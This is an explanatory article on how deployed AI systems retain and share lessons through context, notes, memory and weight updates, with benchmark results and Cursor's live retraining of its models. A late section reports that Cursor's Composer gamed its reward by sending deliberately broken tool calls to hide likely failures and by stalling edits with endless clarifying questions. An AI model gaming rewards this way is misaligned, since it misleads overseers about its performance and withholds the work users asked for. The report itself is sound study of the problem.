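# Whether deployed AI systems keep learning, and how what they learn is shared

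## What it means for a deployed AI system to learn

A deployed AI system is one that serves real users or runs in real equipment, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or the software that steers a driverless car. Most deployed systems run on a model that the developer finished training before release and does not change while people use it. But a growing number carry information from one use to the next, usually by saving notes and loading them later. Researchers discuss this subject under the name "continual learning", which means improving through a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities.

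### A correction on Monday

Suppose that on Monday a programmer asks a coding assistant to install a library. The assistant runs npm, a common tool for installing JavaScript packages, but the project uses a different tool, pnpm. The programmer points this out, and the assistant uses pnpm for the rest of the session. On Tuesday the programmer opens a new session and makes the same request. Whether the assistant uses pnpm this time depends on whether Monday's correction was saved and, if so, where.

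The assistant runs on a large language model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes such a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the model predicts the next word of an unfinished sentence (OpenAI's example is "Instead of turning left, she turned ___"). The predictions are close to random at first, but training adjusts the weights slightly to improve them and repeats this over millions of sentences. The weights come to reflect patterns in the text and do not hold copies of it, though OpenAI concedes that answers can include personal details about people who appear many times on the public internet.

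Inference means using the finished weights to produce an answer. In an ordinary model, inference doesn't change the weights. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights at one moment, and an instance is one running copy of a model. A popular service runs many instances of the same checkpoint at once, so the programmer's two sessions may well run on different machines without a noticeable difference.

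The context is the text that the model receives for the current task. It includes the request, the conversation so far, any files the assistant has opened, and standing instructions from whoever built the product. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes a model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), a probability distribution over what the model does next, where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. For a given model design, experience can change later behaviour only by changing θ or c. If the weights stay constant, all adaptation happens through the input, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out.

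On Monday afternoon, the assistant used pnpm because the correction was in its context, c. Its parameters, θ, had not changed since that morning. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, begins with a fresh context, according to the product's documentation. Unless something outside the conversation preserved the correction, Tuesday's c lacks it, and the assistant is as likely to run npm as it was before the correction.

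### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, replace

A deployed model's weights, θ, stay the same from one day to the next because of the way developers release models. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates the frozen model for abilities and dangers, and deploys it. People use that version for months while the developer collects feedback, trains a successor, evaluates it, and replaces the old model with it. A frozen model's knowledge therefore becomes outdated. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, and its *Choosing a model* page rates the model's knowledge as most reliable only up to January 2025.

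Ordinary chat use does not change the weights of the main public models, including those behind Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that an updated version ships under a new ID. The Oxford paper makes the same claim about OpenAI's models, but its example, GPT-4, is several generations old, and it adds that outsiders can see little of how often developers update a model. Some developers do retrain a live model on user feedback.

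A conversation with ChatGPT can help train a later model without affecting the one that took part in it. OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* can give the impression that the same model keeps learning, because it states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. But ChatGPT is the name of a service, and OpenAI keeps that name when it changes the underlying model.

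Small changes in behaviour are poor evidence of learning, too. The developer can alter the software around a frozen model, such as the safety filters or the code that picks each word from the model's predictions, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally produces minor differences under an unchanged model ID. Word choice is also partly random. If the assistant does use pnpm on Tuesday, it may have done so by chance, or because it opened a project file that mentions pnpm.

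Developers freeze a model's weights partly because updating them takes a lot of work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists what each update requires: training infrastructure, protection against forgetting (new training can damage old abilities), and a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which sells an alternative, but the Oxford authors, who have nothing to sell, stress the same point about evaluation. If the weights kept changing after release, a safety institute's test report would no longer describe the model people were using. In a thought experiment, the Oxford authors imagine an assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who push back against a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so the model gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. This possibility explains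 why developers like to know exactly which weights they have shipped.

### What counts as learning

A deployed AI system learns when it writes something from its use back into itself, so that the earlier experience can influence what it does later. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses this persistence to distinguish learning from other improvements during use. For example, a model may reach a better answer by reasoning for longer, or by producing several answers and choosing among them, but it has not learned if it is exactly the same afterwards.

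People disagree about whether a system has to change its weights to count as learning. Hou and colleagues note that older research on continual learning assumed that learning happens in a dedicated stage before deployment, that it comes from training on supplied data, and that the model's weights hold the result. The Oxford authors reserve the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, and they regard a chatbot that recalls a user's name as only looking something up. Hou and colleagues also count notes, saved skills and revised instructions. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the industry newsletter Gradient Flow, goes further by leaving the mechanism open, but it requires a system to capture its experience, turn it into a durable improvement, check that the improvement breaks nothing else, and carry it forward.

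The broad usage seems better for judging what a system can do. The programmer on Tuesday needs the right command to run, whichever part of the system produces it. Stored experience can also have a large effect. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in streams of related tasks across four environments, one of which was a single code repository. They scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model's average success rate was 28.8% when nothing carried over between tasks. Putting records of its earlier attempts into the context raised the rate to 49.4% in the best version of the method, without changing the weights. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%.

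The narrow usage does reflect a real difference, because how hard a lesson is to inspect and undo depends greatly on where the system stores it.

### Three places to keep a lesson

A deployed system can learn through its context or through an external memory that feeds it. A correction that exists only in the conversation normally lasts as long as the session. To last longer, it has to go into external memory, meaning notes or files outside the weights that the system puts back into the context later. In Claude Code, the programmer can write "use pnpm" in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the assistant loads at the start of each session, or the assistant can save its own note after the correction. The assistant's notes stay on one machine until the user or the assistant edits or deletes them. A team usually shares a project's CLAUDE.md along with the code, and an organisation can install a central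 file for all its developers. Anthropic cautions that the model treats all this text as context and may not follow it, especially where the instructions are vague or contradict each other. A note therefore makes the assistant likely to use the right command in later sessions, but doesn't guarantee it.

A note is simple to remove in principle, but there may be several copies to delete. ChatGPT keeps saved memories separately from chats, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

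**The current model's weights.** If the developer trained the live model on Monday's correction, the lesson would last until later training overwrote it or a new model took over. It would reach everyone whose requests run on those weights. That could be all users or a single customer, because a developer can train a small set of added weights for one deployment without changing the base model. Hou and colleagues rank weights as the place that takes the most resources to write to and gives the most stable recall. External memory takes few resources to write to and is easy for a person to read, but it helps only if the system retrieves the right note at the right time.

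Removing a lesson from the weights is hard because nobody can open the file and find the line about pnpm. The Oxford paper contrasts deleting a document with brain surgery, and says that no reliable method exists for removing one harmful pattern from a model. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this loses everything the model has learned since.

A developer may store users' conversations and train a later model on them, depending on the account and the user's choices. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked consumer users to choose whether it may train on their chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets the retention period for chats at five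 years if the user agrees and 30 days if the user declines. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default.

A lesson that enters a later model's training data helps no one until that model is released. It can then reach all of the model's users, though probably in a different form. As Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains, models do not store text like a database. They also cannot consult their training data after training. A single remark about one project's package manager would most likely have no visible effect. Thousands of similar remarks might teach a model to check which package manager a project uses before installing anything, which is arguably more valuable than remembering the one project's choice.

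Users who turn off Anthropic's training setting keep both new and stored chats out of future training runs. But according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, their data stays in models the company has already trained and in any training already under way.

| Where the lesson sits | How long it lasts | Who benefits | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context or external memory | In context, until the session ends; in notes, until someone edits or deletes them | One user, or a team or organisation that shares the file | Delete the note and any other copies |
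| Current model's weights | Until later training overwrites it or the developer replaces the model | Everyone served by those weights: all users, or one customer with its own version | Return to an earlier checkpoint, which also discards later lessons |
| Data for a later model | As long as the developer keeps the data, then for the life of any model trained on it | All users of the later model, after its release | Delete the data or opt out before training starts |

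The same lesson can be stored in more than one of these places. For example, OpenAI may train its models on what ChatGPT has stored about a user with a personal account, if that user's training setting is on. Deleting the memory next year would not remove it from a model trained on it this year.

### Retaining and sharing

Two separate questions follow. Does a system retain what it meets in use? And does what one system retains reach any others?

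Software can retain a lesson without sharing it, or share it without retaining it, whereas a person who has learned something can usually explain it to others. If Claude Code saves a note on a programmer's laptop to use pnpm, it has retained the lesson, but a teammate's copy of the assistant, running on identical weights, will still use npm. Conversely, a frozen chatbot that keeps nothing from its conversations can still provide training data for its successor.

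Tablan and colleagues tested the two questions separately. They had an AI agent attempt each task in a benchmark of 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank four times. The ordinary agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. A second version wrote itself a short rule after each attempt, knowing only whether it had succeeded. Over the four attempts, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as the ordinary agent. A third version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and it succeeded 2.6 times as often as the ordinary agent. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. This is close to the Monday and Tuesday case because the agent met the same tasks again, so the result is better evidence that an agent can use notes to keep an answer than that it can learn a general skill from them.

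The researchers then froze the notes and swapped them between two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model could read the other's notes but not write its own, so neither retained anything during this second test. With the other's notes, Mistral's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than it had been without notes, and Claude's was about 7 points higher.

This kind of sharing can also do harm. Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, an earlier project whose developers found that one model's notes can make another model perform worse than it would without them, because the notes contain the first model's habits as well as facts about the task.

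## Learning from context, notes and stored memory

A model with frozen weights can learn from an earlier task only if some text from that task is in its current context. In a system with external memory, this takes five steps: feedback appears in the context, the system writes a note about it, the system stores the note, the system retrieves the note during a later task, and the model acts on it. If any step fails, the lesson is lost, so a system with a large memory may still learn very little.

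### How a note gets from one task to the next

Feedback can be an error message, a failed test, a customer's reply or a direct correction, like the programmer's remark about pnpm. It may be hard to interpret, because a customer who stops replying, for example, may be satisfied or may have given up.

A model can use feedback for the rest of the session because the feedback is already in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works until the context fills up, when many agents replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step usually called compaction. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both do this automatically (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026). The summary can leave out important details. Tablan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's memory and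 silently dropped some of the rules on how it should behave.

The feedback outlasts the session only if it is saved as a note, and the hard part is deciding how broadly the lesson applies. From Monday's correction, the assistant could correctly write "this project uses pnpm", or it could write "always use pnpm", which will be wrong in a project that uses npm. Tablan and colleagues built their memory system to limit such mistakes. Their agent saves notes only after a conversation has ended and it has received the outcome, because a note written halfway through may record an error the agent was confident about. It then writes a single rule that pairs a situation with an action. If the agent failed and nobody supplied the right answer, it can only write a rule that warns against what it tried. Longer notes of this kind, called skill files, can also pass between systems.

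A stored note can go out of date. If the programmer's team switches to another package manager, the assistant won't know its note is wrong until a command fails or somebody complains. Stored notes also get cluttered. Generality Labs, a firm that audits AI tests, reviewed a board-game test run by the research organisation Epoch AI. It found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

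A system can bring notes back by loading all of them or by searching for the relevant ones. Loading everything, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md, is dependable for a page of instructions but impractical for ten thousand notes. Mem0, a memory tool, extracts memories automatically and searches them at each step for the ones that seem most relevant (it retrieved ten in the tests by Asawa and colleagues). Search can miss a useful note when the request is worded differently. For example, adding a calendar to a web page probably involves installing a package, but the request doesn't look much like a note about package managers. Tablan and colleagues try to prevent such misses by storing each note with the question a future agent would be likely to ask. Their agent still sees a note only if it decides to search, so they also put a reminder in the first message of each conversation.

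Finally, the model has to use the note in the right cases. A model isn't guaranteed to follow text in its context, as Anthropic cautions about CLAUDE.md. Tablan and colleagues instruct their agent to re-read any verified rule before an important action, then either follow it or state why it doesn't apply.

The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude Code are versions of this loop. The quality of the notes depends a lot on the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra writes unusually precise notes when it plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. It chooses which notes to carry forward and tracks objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation.

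### Does a memory system beat keeping everything?

The simplest alternative to taking notes is to leave the whole history in the context. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches. Because a strong model can score well without learning anything, they built sequences of related problems around patterns that no model could know in advance. The sequences cover six domains: fixing issues in one codebase, monitoring radio signals, estimating patient survival from a series of clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasting furniture sales.

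In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with obscure table and column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score rises as it uses fewer of them. An agent that remembers the layout should need far fewer queries by the tenth question. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of the agent's knowledge outdated. The researchers often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

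To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system on the same problems in two ways. In the "stateful" run it kept its history from one problem to the next, and in the "stateless" run it started afresh each time. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

g<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub><sup>stateful</sup> − r<sub>t</sub><sup>stateless</sup>

The six domains use different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

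normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

For example, if a system averages 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, which is a normalised gain of 25%.

The best system in the paper was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context and no memory system, which had a normalised gain of 25.4%. The same model reached 18.2% when it had to maintain a notepad. ACE, a system that updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, reached 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more to run than any other system.

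Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop the test, maintains a public leaderboard on its *Continual Learning Bench* page. As of 25 November 2026, the page listed 12 systems, and the newest models among them were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so the ranking doesn't cover the strongest current models. The table compares systems that share a model. Reward here measures how well a system performs with its history, on a scale where zero is GPT-5.4's score without any history.

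| Model | How it keeps experience | Gain, Asawa and colleagues | Gain, Snorkel AI | Reward, Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 24.1% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
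| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, which seems a little too strong. It is safer to conclude that the memory systems did not reliably beat plain history. With GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain matched that of plain history in the paper and is higher on the leaderboard, though its reward is still lower because it starts from a lower score when it has no history. The margins of error are also wide, and the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 doubled between the paper and the leaderboard.

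Keeping the full history in context avoids the errors that notes can introduce, but it has a weakness that short tests partly hide. Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment, which depends on reusing old lessons, from the gain on later problems, which depends on adapting to new ones. Sonnet with a notepad did best on the first measure. Full history did well on the second, but GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no benefit on the first. Notes may therefore be more useful over months than in these tests, where each sequence had 12 to 120 problems. Over months, a full history would also outgrow the context, and operators have to pay to process long contexts.

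The top system improved clearly at forecasting sales and monitoring radio signals, but barely improved at poker, clinical studies or the codebase. The codebase result is discouraging for the programmer with the pnpm project, because an agent does better on that sequence by learning its way around one repository.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's test measures whether a model gets better at one difficult activity by repeating it. Models play the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch chose the game because it requires little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

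In July 2026, three AI models did not get noticeably better at a board game with practice, even though they could take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played up to 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from the year before, but they were better from the first playthrough and improved no faster.

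The models' main weakness was in handling fatigue, a penalty that removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. A random player loses 3.5 cards a round to fatigue and an expert loses about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Someone with 24 practice games would normally try more decks.

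Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that an experienced player could think of. Even with these good notes, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking couldn't be the whole explanation. But Epoch later wrote a guide with more explicit steps, which had a larger effect, so part of the problem was how the first guide presented its advice.

Epoch AI now measures learning by comparing two separate runs. In one, the model has ten playthroughs and its score is the better of the last two. In the other, it has only two playthroughs and knows that it should score as high as possible immediately. At the time of the July audit, the difference was negative or too small to distinguish from zero, but that result no longer holds. By October, Epoch had measured a gain of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting, and gains of two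 to three for other leading models. Epoch also saw more capable models take better notes.

In a newer Epoch analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The analysis probably dates from late November 2026 or just after. Its claim that these models are the first seems to conflict with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, but that gain came from a single setting and may not have appeared under the standard one.

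The human results in the comparison come from a small experiment in July and August. Epoch recruited 15 people through the test designers' networks, paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and let them play for up to 60 hours. Two dropped out. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch measures learning by subtracting a person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best score in the final two. This could exaggerate human learning, since the players knew that the early games didn't count. Epoch read the transcripts and found nobody wasting those games. If the method still exaggerates human learning, the models are closer to people than the comparison suggests.

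A model's score can also jump because it finds one trick rather than because it gets better at the game overall. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that lists the researcher's reports. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used it too, and Epoch regards the approach as legitimate. But a test that depends on finding one trick measures general learning poorly, so Epoch banned the card on 22 September 2026 and published a report on the change in October. Several other leading models scored about the same without the card, which suggests that older results are still roughly comparable.

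### Twelve hours on one task

An agent can also learn within a single long task. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, built *EdgeBench* (2026) to measure this. It contains 134 tasks, ranging from scientific analysis and large software projects to formal mathematics, and human experts put an average of 57 hours into each. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time and submit work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns a score or comments.

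An agent's best score rises over a long run even if it learns nothing, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky one. To separate learning from luck, Seed gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, losing everything between them, and only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100 and the restarts 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore added about seven points, much less than the 36.1 the agent scored by starting over each time.

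Seed also compared two context sizes on 42 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) than with room for 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could keep notes and files in their workspace, so the notes did not fully replace the longer history. In Epoch's board game, by contrast, Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 percentage points higher when it compacted its context early, at 250,000 tokens, than when it waited until the context was nearly full. With early compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The right amount of history seems to depend on both the model and the task.

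Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub>/t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time spent, S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling the curve approaches, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time when the agent reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each of the five models' average scores over time.

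Seed's explanation treats a task as a network of parts, in which each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If x is the share already solved, progress depends both on x, which the agent can build on, and on 1 − x, which remains to be done. Seed also assumes that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, so the equation uses the logarithm of time:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

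Solving this equation gives the curve above, but three other S-shaped curves fitted the data almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The data therefore support an S-shaped curve in general much better than they support this particular explanation.

Progress on individual tasks was far less smooth. In one, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback on separate components showed which one was lowering the total. The agent then worked only on that component. By the end, its best score had risen from 42.8 to 67.0.

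Newer models improve faster while working on a task. Seed chose 18 tasks on which different models had similar first scores, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it has doubled roughly every three months. Newer models did not consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best. Because the first scores were similar, a simple head start doesn't explain the larger gains. The gains may still partly reflect general ability rather than learning, since a model that knows more programming can also do more with the same error message.

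### Learning at work

The bank test by Tablan and colleagues is closer to ordinary work than a test with ten identical attempts and an exact score at the end, although another AI model, GPT-5.2, played the customers. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any of them. With corrections after its failures, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth. Its success rate over all four rounds was 17.0%, compared with 6.4% without notes, a 2.6-fold improvement from a very low base. With notes, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

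The first round provides the most useful evidence about how the agent handles new work. By the later tasks in that round, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, but it still did no better than an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task depends on its own rule, so a lesson about one customer's problem has little bearing on the next. The notes helped when a situation came back. The customer's words varied each time, so the agent had to recognise the situation and couldn't just repeat an earlier answer. That could be valuable at a bank, where the same few disputes may come up every day, but people expect much more of a new employee, who should also handle unfamiliar cases better after a month.

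The agents sometimes failed even tasks they had solved before. When Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task in the next round only 65% of the time. The rate was 88% when it had learned from success and failure alone, perhaps because it could more easily repeat a solution it had found itself. Claude Sonnet 5's rate with corrections was 83%.

The feedback in this experiment was also always correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that feedback at work may arrive late, contain mistakes or never come. Their company's product has other features for dealing with unreliable feedback, but the experiment did not test them. A wrong correction could be especially hard to remove from this system, because the agent saves corrections as verified rules and is instructed never to contradict or weaken them.

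A model's progress at a game is a weak guide to how useful it would be in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which had improved greatly over ten rounds of practice at Earthborne Rangers. Hong's test measured how well the models work, not how fast they learn.

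## Updating a model's weights from its use

Developers can also train a model on data from its use, so that it no longer has to find and read a note to apply a lesson. They usually do this between releases. The best-documented exception is Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, which has retrained models on users' reactions and released the updated versions within hours.

### The ordinary update

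OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The effect of user feedback therefore depends on how heavily OpenAI counts it relative to the other signals.

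OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines the promising ones in a single candidate model. Automated tests measure its ability at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff chat with it to see whether anything feels wrong. Safety tests can block the release. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

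In 2025 the leading developers released a new named model every one to four months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Some gaps in 2026 were about as short. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, on 12 August, according to Cursor (2026), which SpaceX had just bought.

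A model's name doesn't reliably show how much the model has changed. Cursor says that the two companies trained Grok 4.7 on a new and larger base model, although the name suggests a small step from Grok 4.6. GPT-4o kept its name through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness.

Outsiders may learn little about updates that don't change the model's name. OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce an April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. It hasn't promised to disclose what user data went into an update or how heavily it weighted that data. OpenAI publishes detailed safety reports, called system cards, for big launches, so a smaller update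 may reach millions of people without one.

### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first tried rapid retraining on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a very large record of what users accept and reject.

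The aim was to stop Tab from making suggestions that users probably don't want. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model doesn't have to be given that chance, because training to maximise the reward pushes it to distinguish suggestions above the threshold from those below it. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

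Cursor then adjusts the weights with a method called policy gradient, which uses this equation:

∇<sub>θ</sub>J = E[R · ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | c)]

J is the average reward, a is the suggestion, c is the code the model sees, and R is the suggestion's reward. The right-hand side is an average over real suggestions and gives the direction in which to move the weights, θ, to raise J. In effect, training makes suggestions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative reward less likely.

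The equation holds only if the data are on-policy, meaning that the suggestions came from the same version of the model that Cursor is training. After each update, the existing data show how users reacted to the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect new data before it can update the model again. With Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

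The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from fewer interruptions.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a much larger model that edits files, runs commands and works through whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

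1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates how the rewards should change the model's weights, and updates all of them.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they measure.
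5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

Coding models are mostly trained in simulated programming environments. These reproduce a computer quite well, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids this problem because the users are real.

The loop also needs a fast way to send new weights to the machines that run the model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied this system, says a full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte. Only some weights change noticeably at each training step, so Fireworks sends just the differences, which can be about 20 times smaller. The servers then pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

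Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. After the live training, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. They also waited 10.3% less time for responses. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't report their margins of error or how many cycles produced them. Still, whether users keep an edit is a fairly good measure of its usefulness, and a better one than asking if they liked it.

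Live training can improve a good model but cannot create one. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that people won't use a bad model, so it would never receive the feedback it needed. Live training is also inefficient because a real user makes a request only once, whereas in a simulation the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. Cursor's expensive chips also sit idle while the company waits for users to react to the latest version, and paying customers experience any strange behaviour.

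Cassano expects Cursor to have to lengthen its five-hour cycle again because users, who currently respond within about an hour of an edit, will respond less often as they give agents longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will at least become clearer, since users will be judging finished work.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on a reward may find ways to raise it without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Composer did this at least twice.

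The first case involved broken tool calls. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in a valid format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid request, so Composer learned to send a deliberately broken one when it was likely to fail the task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken requests as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is often sensible, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. Without a change to the reward, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

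Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in the whole system that collects and scores the data. But they also argue that it is easier to catch in live training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

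That last argument is true but not very reassuring, because such a reward is hard to find. Programmers notice when code doesn't work, but people are less likely to complain about an assistant that agrees with them too much.

### Does the loop still run?

Cursor was still running the loop in spring 2026, but there is no good public evidence that it has continued since. Composer 2 came out in March, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Cassano told Sequoia a few weeks later that Cursor was updating its model from users' reactions and shipping a new version every few hours.

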